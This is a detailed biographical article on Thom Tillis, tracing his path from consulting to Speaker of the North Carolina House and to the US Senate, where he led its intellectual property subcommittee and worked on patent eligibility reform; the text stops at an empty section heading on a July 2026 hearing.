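# Thom Tillis's career, from North Carolina House Speaker to Senate leader on intellectual property

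## From computing and consulting to Speaker of the North Carolina House

Thom Tillis, a Republican, has represented North Carolina in the United States Senate since January 2015. He came to politics in his forties from a career in computing and management consulting, and was Speaker of the North Carolina House of Representatives from 2011 to 2015. He did not run for reelection in 2026, and his Senate term ends on January 3, 2027.

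The North Carolina General Assembly has a House of 120 members and a Senate of 50. House members elect a Speaker when they convene in January of each odd-numbered year. The Speaker presides over debate and appoints committee members and chairs, and so has a large say in which bills reach a vote. The US Senate spreads that kind of power across its committees. Each committee covers a field of law, holds hearings, amends bills and decides whether to send them to the full Senate. The Judiciary Committee, where Tillis later did much of his work, handles courts, judicial and Justice Department nominations, and intellectual property law. A subcommittee is a smaller group of a committee's members that handles one part of its field. The chair is the senior member from the majority party and sets the agenda, and the ranking member is the senior member from the minority. In April 2021, when Democrats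 held the majority, the roster of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2021) listed Richard Durbin of Illinois as chair, Charles Grassley of Iowa as ranking member, and Tillis as tenth of the eleven Republicans.

### Records, computers and consulting

Tillis finished high school near Nashville in 1978 and took a job in a records warehouse instead of going to college. Within six months he thought this "a horrible, horrible mistake", he told Edward Martin for the 2012 profile *Business's man*. He took courses at technical schools, won a promotion, and in 1981 moved to Provident Life and Accident, an insurance company in Chattanooga. Estal Fain, the manager who hired him, had already rejected eight candidates, according to the Charlotte Observer's *The rise of Thom Tillis*, published three days before Tillis became Speaker.

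Provident had thousands of records to index and automate when personal computers were new and mainframes could do little. To handle them, it developed an imaging system with Wang Laboratories, a computer company based outside Boston. Tillis learned systems analysis during the project, partly from community college classes. Two years later Wang hired him to manage a research and development team. He spent two and a half years in Boston before Wang moved him back to Chattanooga and then to Atlanta.

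Price Waterhouse, the accounting and consulting firm, recruited Tillis in 1990 and made him a partner in 1996, after six years at a firm where making partner could take eight. The job required a four-year degree, so he studied for one through a University of Maryland extension program. Most of his advancement came before he finished the degree, which Martin dates to 1996. The official congressional biography, which Voteview reproduces, and a fact sheet from the Associated Press (2014) give 1997, and the Observer reports that he graduated a year after he made partner.

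His main client was NationsBank, the Charlotte bank that became Bank of America in 1998. That year he moved his family to Cornelius, a fast-growing suburb north of Charlotte. When PricewaterhouseCoopers sold its consulting arm to IBM in 2002, Tillis went with it. He left IBM in April 2009, giving up more than $500,000 a year, and later earned $38,151 a year as Speaker.

### Cornelius and the 2006 primary

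Tillis entered public life in 2002, when he joined the Cornelius parks and recreation board to help get a mountain bike trail built in the town. The next year, ten candidates ran for five seats on the town board, and Tillis tied for second place with an incumbent, Jim Bensman. A voter settled the tie by pulling Bensman's name out of a hat. Charlotte Magazine's 2013 profile *Thom Tillis Is the Strategist* reports that Bensman got a four-year term and Tillis a two-year one, and that Tillis later said he would probably have served out the longer term had he won it.

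The short term left Tillis free in 2006 to challenge John Rhodes, the Republican who held the area's state House seat. Rhodes was a combative conservative with a reputation for obstruction in the Democratic-controlled House. Tillis sought out Paul Shumaker, a veteran Republican consultant. According to Shumaker, Tillis talked about burn rate and cash flow and hardly at all about issues. Rhodes attacked Tillis for not being a native North Carolinian, but the campaign was happy for him to continue because Shumaker's polling showed that more than half of the district's residents had also come from other states.

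Tillis won the Republican primary on May 2, 2006, by 1,805 votes to 1,061. No Democrat ran, so the primary in effect decided the seat. He was also unopposed in the next three elections.

### Winning the House and the Speaker's chair

In his first two terms Tillis chaired no committee and never moved off the back row, though his colleagues made him minority whip, the member who rounds up the party's votes, for 2009 and 2010. He rose through the campaign to win a majority. In a Senate speech of July 2025, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), Tillis said he had quit his job because he was so convinced that President Obama's health law was wrong. That account doesn't fit the dates well, because he left IBM in April 2009, before Democrats in Congress had published a draft of the law. Opposition to the law certainly helped Republicans by the fall of 2010, but Tillis told the Observer in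 2011 that he had been willing to "bet a couple years' salary" on the campaign, which sounds closer to his original reason for quitting.

Democrats then held the House by 68 seats to 52. In early 2010, the House Republicans hired Scott Laster to run their campaign organization. He and Tillis picked districts that might switch parties and toured them from August to October, visiting newspapers and civic clubs. Laster kept spreadsheets of each candidate's cash, contributions and contact with voters. Tillis put 45,000 miles on his pickup over a year and a half. He ran unopposed but raised more than $400,000 for his own race, mostly from political action committees in industries such as health care, energy and banking, and passed much of it to the state party.

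Republicans won 67 seats to the Democrats' 52, and one unaffiliated member sided with them. It is hard to tell how much Tillis contributed, because the party gained legislatures across the country that November and had large donors in North Carolina. Art Pope, a retail executive and former legislator, put $2.2 million into 22 of the state's legislative races together with his family and groups linked to him, according to an Institute for Southern Studies count reported by Charlotte Magazine. But the Republicans who would choose the next Speaker had seen Tillis work for their seats. They met behind closed doors on November 20 and picked him by secret ballot, according to the Associated Press' *Tillis is NC GOP's choice to be House speaker*. He beat three colleagues, including Paul Stam, the party's leader in the House, as WFAE's *Meck's Thom Tillis To Be House Speaker* (2010) reported.

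The full House confirmed the choice on January 26, 2011, by 74 votes to 46. The votes in favor came from 67 Republicans, six Democrats and the unaffiliated member, according to *General Assembly opens historic session with big task ahead* (2011), a news report from that week.

In the same 2025 speech, Tillis wrongly called himself the second Republican Speaker since the Civil War. Two Republicans, Joseph Holden and William Moore, held the post between 1868 and 1870. Populists and Republicans together elected another Republican, Zeb Walser, in 1895, and Harold Brubaker served from 1995 to 1998. Tillis was therefore the fifth, as biographies usually say, or the sixth if one counts Richard Morgan, a Republican who shared the office with a Democrat in 2003 and 2004. Tillis would be the second only if the count started in 1900 and excluded Morgan.

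### Running the House

WRAL's *GOP-led legislature begins with budget, maps ahead* reported on opening day that the new majority faced a projected shortfall of $3.7 billion, nearly a fifth of the state budget, and had promised not to extend temporary tax increases that Democrats had passed in 2009. Tillis gave every member a red wristband with the words "Jobs" and "Economy," to snap whenever their minds wandered to anything else.

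Tillis ran the House using methods from consulting. His staff coded bills green, yellow or red to show whether they should proceed. Petitioners whose ideas did not fit the program got a small crystal pig with wings and an invitation to come back when it flew. He also abolished a rule Republicans had resented in the minority, which let committees restrict amendments on the floor. But Democrats thought he was otherwise ungenerous to the minority. Ray Rapp, one of their floor leaders, told Martin that Republicans had cut off debate 35 times in Tillis's first twelve months, compared with seven times in four years under the previous Speaker.

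In January 2012, control of the calendar helped House Republicans override a veto by Governor Beverly Perdue, a Democrat. She had vetoed a bill to stop the state from deducting teachers' association dues from paychecks. An override takes three-fifths of the members present and voting, which in a full House means 72, more than the Republicans had. The House voted at 12:45 in the morning, after many Democrats had gone home. With 114 members voting, the override needed 69 votes, and it passed 69 to 45.

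Republicans no longer needed such maneuvers after the 2012 elections, when they won three-fifths of both chambers and a Republican, Pat McCrory, became governor. The House re-elected Tillis as Speaker in January 2013. He sponsored only five bills that year, none of them controversial, so his role in the laws described below was mostly to bring them to the floor, negotiate with the Senate and defend them in public.

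### Taxes

Pope told Martin in 2012 that North Carolina's tax rates were still uncompetitive with South Carolina's, and Tillis agreed that the cuts made so far were not enough. In July 2013, a tax overhaul, Session Law 2013-316, replaced the three personal income tax rates of 6, 7 and 7.75 percent with a single rate of 5.8 percent in 2014 and 5.75 percent from 2015. It also cut the corporate rate from 6.9 percent to 6 and then 5, with further cuts to 4 and 3 percent if revenue met set targets. To pay for part of this, lawmakers extended the sales tax to more services and dropped several deductions, including the exemption for the first $50,000 of business income, which Pope had counted among Tillis's achievements the year before.

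Legislative analysts expected the law to cost about $2.4 billion over five years. Critics objected that the highest earners saved the most, while low earners would pay more sales tax and lose the state's earned income tax credit, which the legislature let lapse at the end of 2013. Revenue met the targets, the corporate rate fell to 3 percent in 2017, and later legislatures kept cutting both taxes. It is unclear whether the cuts caused the growth, because the whole country was recovering from a recession in those years. In the retirement statement that Carolina Journal printed in 2025, Tillis listed "historic tax reform" among the work he was proudest of.

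### Medicaid

The 2010 health law offered states federal money to extend Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, to adults earning up to 138 percent of the poverty line. The federal government would pay the full cost for three years and 90 percent in the long run. A 2012 Supreme Court ruling allowed states to refuse, and North Carolina did so in March 2013, when McCrory signed a law barring state agencies from expanding the program without the legislature's consent.

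Tillis and his allies argued that the existing Medicaid program kept overrunning its budget and that the federal government might later cut its share and leave the state to pay the difference. Expansion would have given coverage to roughly 500,000 people, mostly at federal expense. The refusal to expand became a main grievance of the Moral Monday protests, the weekly demonstrations that the state NAACP led at the legislature. In 2014, police arrested 14 people at a sit-in in Tillis's office. His remarks at a 2011 town hall had not helped, because he had said "we must divide and conquer", meaning that disabled people who needed public aid should be set against those whose need he blamed on their own choices.

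The state's refusal to expand Medicaid lasted ten years. The legislature, still under Republican control, approved expansion in March 2023, and coverage began that December. In 2025 Tillis, by then a senator, broke with his party over cuts to Medicaid.

### Compensation for forced sterilization

Between 1929 and 1974 North Carolina sterilized about 7,600 people under a eugenics law, many of them poor, disabled or very young, and in the later years disproportionately Black women. Larry Womble, a Democratic representative from Winston-Salem, had sought compensation for the victims for about a decade. Tillis took up the cause, and in 2012 the House passed a bill to pay each living victim $50,000. The state Senate, also controlled by Republicans, would not fund it. Some senators objected to the cost, and some asked where compensation for past wrongs would end.

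The 2013 budget finally set aside $10 million for the victims to share equally. The state approved 220 of nearly 800 claims, and the first checks, for $20,000 each, went out in October 2014. The law covered only cases that had gone through the state eugenics board, which excluded many claimants who had been sterilized by county officials or doctors without the board's approval. It also gave nothing to the families of victims who had died before the end of June 2013. North Carolina was the first state to pay victims, and Virginia followed in 2015. In his 2025 statement, Tillis listed the compensation first among the bipartisan achievements he was most proud of.

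### The voting law

Republicans first passed a photo ID requirement for voters in 2011, but Perdue vetoed it. They introduced a new bill, H.B. 589, on April 4, 2013, according to agreed facts from a later lawsuit, published by Democracy Docket (2024). That same month, a top aide to Tillis asked the state election board for a breakdown, by race, of registered voters with no driver's license number. The Washington Post's *Inside the GOP creation of the N.C. voting bill dubbed the 'monster' law* describes the documents that revealed the request, which civil rights groups obtained through the courts.

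Tillis said he wanted the data to make sure the bill would not violate federal laws against discrimination. That need was reasonable in April 2013, because forty North Carolina jurisdictions still came under Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act, so the state had to show the Justice Department that any change in its voting rules would not set back minority voters.

On June 25 the Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Shelby County v. Holder*. The next day the chairman of the state Senate's rules committee announced that a much larger bill was coming. The earlier version had accepted any government-issued ID, but the final one dropped many of the kinds that Black voters used. It also cut early voting from 17 days to 10 and ended same-day registration, the counting of ballots cast in the wrong precinct, and preregistration of 16- and 17-year-olds. Legislators had also asked for racial data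 on several of these practices. In 2012, 64 percent of Black voters had voted early, compared with 49 percent of white voters. Both chambers passed the bill on party lines, and McCrory signed it on August 12.

The state defended the law as a protection against fraud, and a federal trial judge upheld all of it in April 2016. Three months later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed that judgment in *North Carolina State Conference of the NAACP v. McCrory*. The judges found that the legislature had acted with discriminatory intent and wrote that the provisions "target African Americans with almost surgical precision". The Election Law Blog reproduced a different explanation from Carter Wrenn, a longtime Republican consultant in the state, who said the purpose was to protect the majority and Black voters "just ended up in the middle of it because they vote Democrat". Under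 the court's ruling, however, restricting a racial group's access to the ballot because its members vote for the other party is intentional discrimination, even where nobody acts out of racial hatred.

The opinion refers to "the legislature" throughout and makes no finding about Tillis himself. The harshest provisions came from the state Senate, but the House he led accepted them, and as a US senator he joined a brief asking the Fourth Circuit to uphold the law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the state's appeal in May 2017, which left the ruling in place. Photo ID returned when voters added it to the state constitution in 2018, and the law that put the amendment into effect went to trial in federal court in May 2024, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

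### Redistricting

The 2011 majority also redrew the state's congressional and legislative districts after the census, and the governor cannot veto those maps. In May 2017 the Supreme Court struck down two of the congressional districts, which, according to a summary on the Election Law Blog, had "sought to limit black voters' clout". Two weeks later it upheld a ruling that 28 state legislative districts were unconstitutional racial gerrymanders. By then, the legislative maps had been used in three elections. The congressional map had been used in two, in 2012 and 2014, before a federal court ruling forced lawmakers to replace it in February 2016. Tillis had already left the state House, having run for the US Senate in 2014 instead of seeking another term.

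## Election to the Senate and work on the Judiciary Committee

### The 2014 race

Tillis remained Speaker while he ran for the Senate seat held by Kay Hagan, a first-term Democrat. Hers was one of seven Democratic seats up for election that year in states Mitt Romney had carried in 2012.

Eight Republicans entered the primary. Romney, Jeb Bush, Governor McCrory and the US Chamber of Commerce endorsed Tillis. Senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee backed Greg Brannon, a physician and Tea Party activist, and Mike Huckabee backed Mark Harris, a Baptist pastor from Charlotte. Tillis skipped four candidate forums and one of the three televised debates to make his nomination look inevitable, although an early March poll showed him tied with Brannon at 14 percent. Critics objected that he was raising money from groups lobbying the House he ran. On May 6 he won 45.7 percent of the vote, to about 27 percent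 for Brannon and 18 percent for Harris. That put him above the 40 percent then needed to avoid a runoff, in which Brannon could have united Tillis's opponents.

Hagan campaigned against the legislature's record, especially on school spending. Tillis attacked her for voting with President Obama about 95 percent of the time. In the fall, he also accused her of neglecting the threat from the Islamic State, after she acknowledged missing an Armed Services Committee hearing to attend a fundraiser. Tillis won on November 4 by 1,423,259 votes to 1,377,651, a margin of about 1.6 points. His 48.8 percent was the lowest winning share in any US Senate election in the state's history. Sean Haugh, a Libertarian, received 109,100 votes, more than twice Tillis's margin. John Rhodes, whom Tillis had unseated in 2006, ran as a write-in candidate and received 621.

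Outside groups spent far more on attacking the candidates than on promoting them. According to OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, they spent $44 million to help Hagan, including $35.5 million on attacking Tillis. They spent $34.6 million to help Tillis, including $20.9 million on attacking Hagan. About $22.9 million of the spending that helped Tillis came from groups that do not disclose their donors.

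### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, news organizations reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had acquired the personal information of more than 50 million Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to share it. Tillis's campaign and the state Republican Party had both hired the firm in 2014. The campaign paid it $130,000 over 2014 and 2015, and the party paid it $215,000, according to WFAE (2018). Leslie, in *Tillis may have benefited from Facebook data breach*, reported that only $30,000 of the campaign's payments and $150,000 of the party's dated from 2014. In a statement carried by the Richmond Observer (2018), Democrats asked why the campaign had paid the other $100,000 after it had won. The 2015 payments may have been for earlier work. The state party's director said in 2018 that the party had not engaged the firm for nearly four years, which would be consistent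 with that explanation of the party's payment.

In a case study that Leslie quoted, which was also an advertisement for the company, the firm said it had built "psychographic profiles for all voters in North Carolina", estimating each voter's personality, and used them to tailor messages to different groups. It said mail and phone calls reached more than 128,000 voters and raised turnout by more than 12 percent. Even if that meant 12 extra voters for every hundred contacted, the total would be about 15,400 people, a third of Tillis's margin, and not all of them would have voted for him. This estimate leaves out people who would have voted anyway but changed their minds about whom to support.

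According to a second claim, the firm's models identified a large group of voters who cared most about foreign affairs, and this encouraged Tillis to shift his focus from state education policy to ISIS. *Factual and Legal Analysis*, a 2019 document from the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, cited the firm's own papers and a Bloomberg article for the claim. The data may have contributed to the shift, but Republicans across the country were making the same argument that fall, and Hagan's missed hearing gave Tillis an obvious reason to join them.

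The Federal Election Commission (FEC) considered whether foreign employees of Cambridge Analytica had taken part in the Tillis campaign's decisions. Foreign nationals may sell services to an American campaign but may not take part in its decisions. Christopher Wylie, a Canadian former employee, said that three or four of the firm's foreign staff had worked inside the campaign in Raleigh. The campaign and the party replied that the staff had worked with the party. In July 2019 the FEC voted 4-0 that there was reason to believe the Tillis committee had broken the rule, a finding that opens an investigation but does not establish a violation.

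The investigation made little progress. Wylie never answered a subpoena, and British regulators, who held about 400 terabytes of the firm's data, concluded that they could not share it. Paul Shumaker, Tillis's consultant since 2006, swore that the firm had supplied data for targeting voters and "had nothing to do with decisions about expenditures". In August 2021, the FEC's *Second General Counsel's Report* recommended ending the investigation because the evidence was insufficient and the time limit had apparently run out, and the commission closed the file that September. Commissioners Broussard and Weintraub complained in their *Statement of Reasons* that the inquiry "never gained traction" and that the agency had lacked a quorum for most of it.

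The case therefore ended without a finding on whether the campaign had broken the law, and it produced no estimate of how many votes the firm had changed. Tillis said the firm had provided "limited services" and that he would be disturbed if it had misled his campaign. Michael Bitzer, a political scientist at Catawba College, told WFDD (2018) that the 2014 work might have been a test run for 2016, but that much about it was unknown.

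### Reelection in 2020

Tillis first ran into serious trouble with his own party over the border wall. In February 2019 he announced he would vote against President Trump's declaration of a national emergency, which Trump was using to move military construction money to the wall. Less than three weeks later, with conservatives threatening a primary challenge, he voted to let the declaration stand.

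Garland Tucker, a conservative businessman, challenged Tillis anyway and put $1.3 million into the race. But Trump endorsed Tillis along with the other Republican senators up for election, and Tucker withdrew in December 2019. Tillis won the March primary with 78 percent of the vote.

His Democratic opponent, Cal Cunningham, led in the polls for most of 2020. In October Cunningham acknowledged an extramarital affair, and his lead fell below two points by Election Day. Tillis won 48.7 percent to 46.9 percent. The affair probably helped him, but polls that year overstated Democratic support in many states, and Trump also carried North Carolina, by about 1.3 points. Tillis's share was slightly below his record low of 2014, so he won both Senate terms without a majority.

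### On the Judiciary Committee

Tillis joined the Judiciary Committee when he entered the Senate in January 2015. Its members question judicial and Justice Department nominees before voting on them, and they also oversee the department. In 2019 Tillis chaired the committee's intellectual property subcommittee and served on the subcommittees for immigration, crime, and oversight of agencies and courts.

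His best-known bill there, outside intellectual property, was meant to protect Robert Mueller, whom the Justice Department had appointed special counsel in May 2017 to investigate Russian interference in the 2016 election. That August, Tillis and Christopher Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the bill to let a special counsel challenge a dismissal before a panel of three federal judges. Department rules already required good cause for a dismissal, but the department could repeal them. Tillis told Republican critics that they would have demanded the same bill if Hillary Clinton had been president.

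He and Coons merged their bill with a similar one, and the committee approved it by 14 votes to 7 in April 2018. Tillis was one of four Republicans who voted for it. Opponents argued that Congress could not constitutionally limit the president's power to remove an executive official. Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, refused to hold a vote, and in November he blocked an attempt to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can stop. Jeff Flake, another Republican on the committee, then withheld his vote from judicial nominees to try to force a vote on the bill, but Tillis did not join him. The bill had not become law when Mueller finished his work in March 2019.

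Tillis followed his party on Supreme Court vacancies both times, taking positions that are hard to reconcile. After Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, Tillis at first warned that Republicans would look like obstructionists if they rejected a nominee sight unseen. Within days, he and the committee's other Republicans signed a letter refusing to hold hearings for anyone President Obama might name. About seven months before the election, Tillis said the Senate majority was giving the American people "a voice to determine the direction of the Supreme Court".

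Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September 2020, less than two months before an election, and the next day Tillis promised to support Trump's nominee. He said that the 2016 vacancy had arisen under divided government and a departing president, whereas Trump was running for reelection and would answer to voters for his choice. Those differences were real, but his main reason for waiting in 2016 had been to let voters speak first, and that reason applied at least as strongly with the election so much closer. The Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett eight days before the election, with Tillis voting in favor.

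In May 2025 Tillis used the committee's power against Trump, who had nominated Ed Martin, then interim US attorney in Washington, to hold the post permanently. Tillis told the White House he would not support Martin. Williams, in *Sen. Thom Tillis announces he's not seeking reelection*, attributed the decision to Martin's disparagement of the police officers who responded to the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. The columnist Estrich, in *Cheers for Senator Thom Tillis*, reported that Tillis objected to Martin's legal work for rioters. Tillis told reporters he would probably have supported Martin anywhere but the district where the riot took place, which fits either account.

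Republicans had a 12–10 majority on the committee, so Tillis's opposition could produce a tie and keep the committee from recommending Martin. Trump withdrew the nomination two days later, then gave Martin jobs in the Justice Department that didn't require a Senate vote. Tillis had still kept Martin out of the most important federal prosecutor's office in the capital, at a time when Tillis expected to face Republican primary voters in 2026.

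Tillis had been less firm that January, when he voted to confirm Pete Hegseth as defense secretary. The Senate split 50-50 and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie, so a no vote from Tillis would have defeated the nomination. In his 2026 memoir, Tillis called his vote the "biggest regret" of his career, according to Weston (2026), in *Outgoing North Carolina GOP Senator releases sharp new memoir ripping into Trump*.

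### Guns, marriage and the record of voting with Trump

Tillis boasted in 2017 that he had "not deviated once" from Trump's position on a nomination or vote, and by January 2021 he had voted with Trump about 90 percent of the time. Political scientists score members of Congress by their votes, from -1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Michigan Public's *When does a conservative lawmaker become moderate* (2025) reported a score of 0.389 for Tillis and an estimated 0.403 for Trump. In *How to Lose Friends and Fake Bravery* (2026), Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, used Tillis's voting record to dispute his image as someone who stood up to Trump.

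These figures show that Tillis was a conservative who usually supported the president, but they count only Senate floor votes. They leave out two of his clearest breaks with Trump, over the Mueller bill and the Martin nomination, because neither reached the floor.

His main compromises with Democrats came in 2022, under President Biden. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Tillis was one of four senators who led negotiations on the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act. It tightened background checks for buyers under 21 and paid for school safety and mental health programs. It also offered states money for red flag laws, which let courts temporarily take guns from people they consider dangerous. Fifteen Republican senators voted for the act.

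That November Tillis was among 12 Republicans who voted for the Respect for Marriage Act, which passed the Senate 61-36. The law requires states to recognize same-sex marriages performed legally elsewhere, but not to issue new licenses if the Supreme Court reverses its 2015 ruling that legalized such marriages nationwide. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, said Tillis also kept calling during a recess to suggest colleagues she should talk to about the bill (Specht, 2023, *Tillis vote shows shift in same-sex marriage position*).

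As Speaker, he had helped put a ban on same-sex marriage in the state constitution in 2012, though he admitted doubts about government's role in personal life and predicted voters would repeal it within 20 years. He explained his later vote by saying the facts had changed, because more than a million people were now in same-sex marriages or civil unions and deserved some certainty. Specht rated the shift a "Half Flip" because the act would still let North Carolina stop issuing same-sex marriage licenses. Tillis was wary of being called bipartisan. He told The Washington Post that he worked with the other party "on a transactional basis", in remarks WAVY repeated.

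### The 2023 censure

On June 10, 2023, delegates to the state Republican convention in Greensboro censured Tillis by 799 votes to 361, just over the two-thirds they needed. According to Schoenbaum (2023), in *North Carolina GOP votes to censure Sen. Tillis*, the party had 1,801 voting delegates, so fewer than half voted for the censure.

The resolution condemned "blatant violations of our party platform" without listing any, according to Carolina Journal's *NCGOP convention delegates vote to censure Tillis*. The Washington Stand's *Thom Tillis Censured by State GOP over Same-Sex Marriage Vote* (2023) reported that the resolution named immigration and red flag laws, but the outlet, which supported the censure, had not obtained the full text.

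Some delegates objected to Tillis's vote for the marriage act because the party platform defined marriage as the union of one man and one woman. The party's executive committee had already objected to the vote in December 2022. Other delegates opposed the gun law or his talks with Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona on a path to citizenship for some immigrants in the country illegally. In WRAL's *NC GOP votes to censure Republican U.S. Sen. Thom Tillis*, Mark Brody, a state representative who had served with Tillis, said anger had been building since the 2019 dispute over wall money. He called the marriage act the final straw and said the party had to set a standard and let the public decide.

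Tillis's spokesman, Daniel Keylin, responded that the senator "keeps his promises and delivers results" and would never apologize for his work on tax cuts, border security, school safety and protections for churches. McCrory and Jim Martin, both former Republican governors, opposed the censure. State senator Jim Burgin also opposed it, and pointed out to Schoenbaum that his own vote for a 12-week abortion ban fell short of the platform too, which held that life begins at conception. Wayne King, a former vice chairman of the state party, warned that punishing compromise would drive away independents in a closely divided state.

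The censure carried no penalty, but it showed how vulnerable Tillis would be to a primary challenge in 2026. His approval rating in High Point University polls had fallen from 33 percent in 2020 to 23 percent in August 2022, although more than a third of voters in the later poll did not know enough about him to judge.

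## Leading the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee

Tillis had the most influence in the Senate on intellectual property. On February 7, 2019, the Judiciary Committee revived its IP subcommittee, with Tillis as chair and Christopher Coons, his partner on the Mueller bill, as ranking member. The committee had not had an IP subcommittee since 2007, according to IPWatchdog's *As Momentum For a 101 Fix Builds on Capitol Hill*. The subcommittee oversees the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office, and covers patents, copyrights, trademarks and trade secrets (Office of Senator Thom Tillis, 2019).

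Tillis remained the subcommittee's senior Republican from then on, but he chaired it only while his party controlled the Senate. When Democrats took control in 2021, many people in the patent world hoped Coons would become chair, but a new Democratic rule spread such posts more evenly among senators and the job went to Patrick Leahy of Vermont, IPWatchdog reported. Leahy retired two years later and Coons took over, with Tillis still the ranking member, according to Managing IP's *Chris Coons appointed chair of US Senate IP subcommittee*. Tillis became chair again in February 2025.

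### Why a consultant took up patents

Tillis is not a lawyer. He told the American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA, 2020) that his interest in intellectual property came from his years in the technology industry. He said he had seen its value to growing companies as a consultant at PricewaterhouseCoopers and then at IBM, which is famous for its many patents. He also had a local reason to care about the subject, since North Carolina has large research universities and many companies that depend on patents. His basic argument was that nobody would pay to develop new drugs or technologies if competitors could copy them freely.

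Tillis did not want to strengthen every patent, however. In 2015 the Judiciary Committee debated the PATENT Act, a bill against abusive patent lawsuits, and he offered two amendments. One would have extended by eight years a special procedure for challenging patents on financial business methods. The other would have protected patents on federally approved drugs from inter partes review, in which a challenger asks the Patent Office, instead of a court, to cancel a patent. Both positions suited big employers in his state, namely banks in Charlotte and drug companies around Raleigh and Durham. His later bill on patent eligibility similarly favored medicine over business methods.

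### How a chair moves a bill

A subcommittee chair has the most control early in the legislative process. The chair picks the subjects, calls hearings and invites the witnesses, while staff meet with the companies, universities and advocacy groups that a change in the law would affect. The sponsors may then publish a discussion draft for comment before formally introducing a bill. Many efforts end at this stage because the groups cannot agree.

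Any senator can introduce a bill, but the chair of the full Judiciary Committee decides whether to schedule a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The majority leader, who controls the Senate floor, can then try to pass the bill by unanimous consent, as with the Mueller bill, or spend several days of floor time on it and find the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The House must then pass the same text and the president must sign it. The PATENT Act cleared the committee in 2015 but never got a floor vote.

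As a shortcut, congressional leaders can also add a small bill to a large one that Congress has to pass, such as a spending bill. Tillis's main successes on intellectual property came that way.

### What became law

The subcommittee held 17 hearings in 2019 and 2020, by its own count. Tillis held more than 90 meetings with interested groups in the first year and more than 50 in the second. He also led or co-sponsored 11 bills on intellectual property. Three of the measures he backed became law on December 27, 2020, when President Trump signed a government spending and pandemic relief package.

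Tillis wrote one of them, the Protecting Lawful Streaming Act. Under the old law, people who sold pirated copies on a large scale could face felony charges, but those who streamed the same films could face only misdemeanor charges, even if they made millions of dollars. Tillis told AIPLA that he and his staff had spent six months working to close this gap. The act made it a felony to run a commercial service designed mainly for illegal streaming, with prison terms of up to ten years for repeat offenders. It does not apply to viewers. Tillis noted that an internet industry leader had told his subcommittee that most piracy originates outside the United States, so the act's effect on piracy was always going to be limited.

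He had introduced the Trademark Modernization Act in March 2020 with support from both parties and both chambers. It dealt with a surge in fraudulent trademark registrations, many from China, for brands nobody was using. Such registrations can keep honest businesses from registering similar names. The act created quicker procedures for asking the Patent and Trademark Office to cancel them. Tillis also co-sponsored the CASE Act, which set up a tribunal for copyright claims of up to $30,000. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, led that bill in the Senate.

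Tillis had much less success changing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that protects websites from liability for their users' piracy if they remove material when its owner complains. He spent 2020 reviewing the law. Copyright owners must send a new notice each time someone uploads the same film or song, and Tillis wanted websites to keep such material down after one notice. He published a draft bill in December 2020, and in 2022 he and Leahy introduced a narrower bill on technical measures against piracy, but neither became law. Their Unleashing American Innovators Act did become law, when Congress added it to a spending bill in December 2022. It cut patent fees for small businesses and individual inventors and required the Patent Office to open a branch in the Southeast.

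### The rulings behind PERA

Patent eligibility was the main reason for the 2019 meetings, and Tillis was still working on it in his last year in office. Section 101 of the Patent Act extends eligibility to any new and useful process, machine, manufactured article or composition of matter. The Supreme Court has long made exceptions for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, and it applied them more broadly in four rulings between 2010 and 2014.

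In *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010), the Court rejected a patent on a method of hedging against price changes. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), it rejected a patent on adjusting a drug's dose by measuring the level of its by-products in the blood, because the relation between that level and the right dose was a law of nature and the other steps were routine. In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), it ruled that isolating naturally occurring DNA did not make it eligible for a patent. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), it ruled that using an ordinary computer to carry out an abstract idea did not make the idea eligible. Judges now ask whether a patent covers one of the exceptions and, if it does, whether it adds an "inventive concept".

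These rulings especially weakened patents on medical tests. Sequenom developed a blood test for pregnant women that could detect fetal abnormalities without the risks of an invasive procedure. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, struck down the company's patents in 2015, although one judge wrote that the invention deserved protection and that *Mayo* bound him to rule against it. When the same court refused in 2019 to reconsider a ruling against another diagnostic patent, several judges called on Congress to act, according to *Congress Should Pass PERA to Fix What the Supreme Court Unintentionally Broke* (2026), a paper from the Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), which campaigns for stronger patent rights.

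### From the 2019 draft to the 2025 bill

Tillis and Coons published a draft in May 2019 that would have abolished the Court's exceptions, and held three hearings on it in June with 45 witnesses. Most of the witnesses thought the current rules were unworkable, but some thought they encouraged innovation and protected basic research. The AAMC, which represents medical schools, warned the two senators that the draft would end the ban on patenting human DNA sequences. By July 2020 Tillis had given up on a broad bill for the time being. He told AIPLA that he saw no path forward without agreement among the groups involved. He promised a narrow fix for diagnostic tests as "a temporary Band-Aid", but Congress did not pass one.

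He introduced PERA in August 2022, when Democrats controlled the Senate and he could not schedule a hearing. Coons joined him on a new version in June 2023 and, as chair, held a hearing on it in January 2024. IPWatchdog's *Witnesses Clash Over Potential Pros and Cons of PERA* (2024) reported that most of the eight witnesses wanted the bill to pass quickly. Independent inventors feared it would replace one confusing set of rules with another and leave most AI inventions ineligible.

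The two senators tried again in 2025 with S. 1546. Like the earlier versions, it would replace the Court's exceptions with a fixed list of exclusions. Nobody could patent a mathematical formula by itself, a process that takes place only in the human mind or in nature, or an unmodified gene or natural material. The bill would also exclude processes that are "substantially" economic, financial, business, social, cultural or artistic, unless they cannot practically work without a machine. These rules would allow patents on many diagnostic tests and much software, but not on a business method simply run on a computer.

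PERA had few sponsors for a bill with such a long history. In a July 2026 letter, C4IP (2026) thanked four senators (Tillis, Coons, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Mazie Hirono of Hawaii) and two House members.

### The hearing of July 14, 2026

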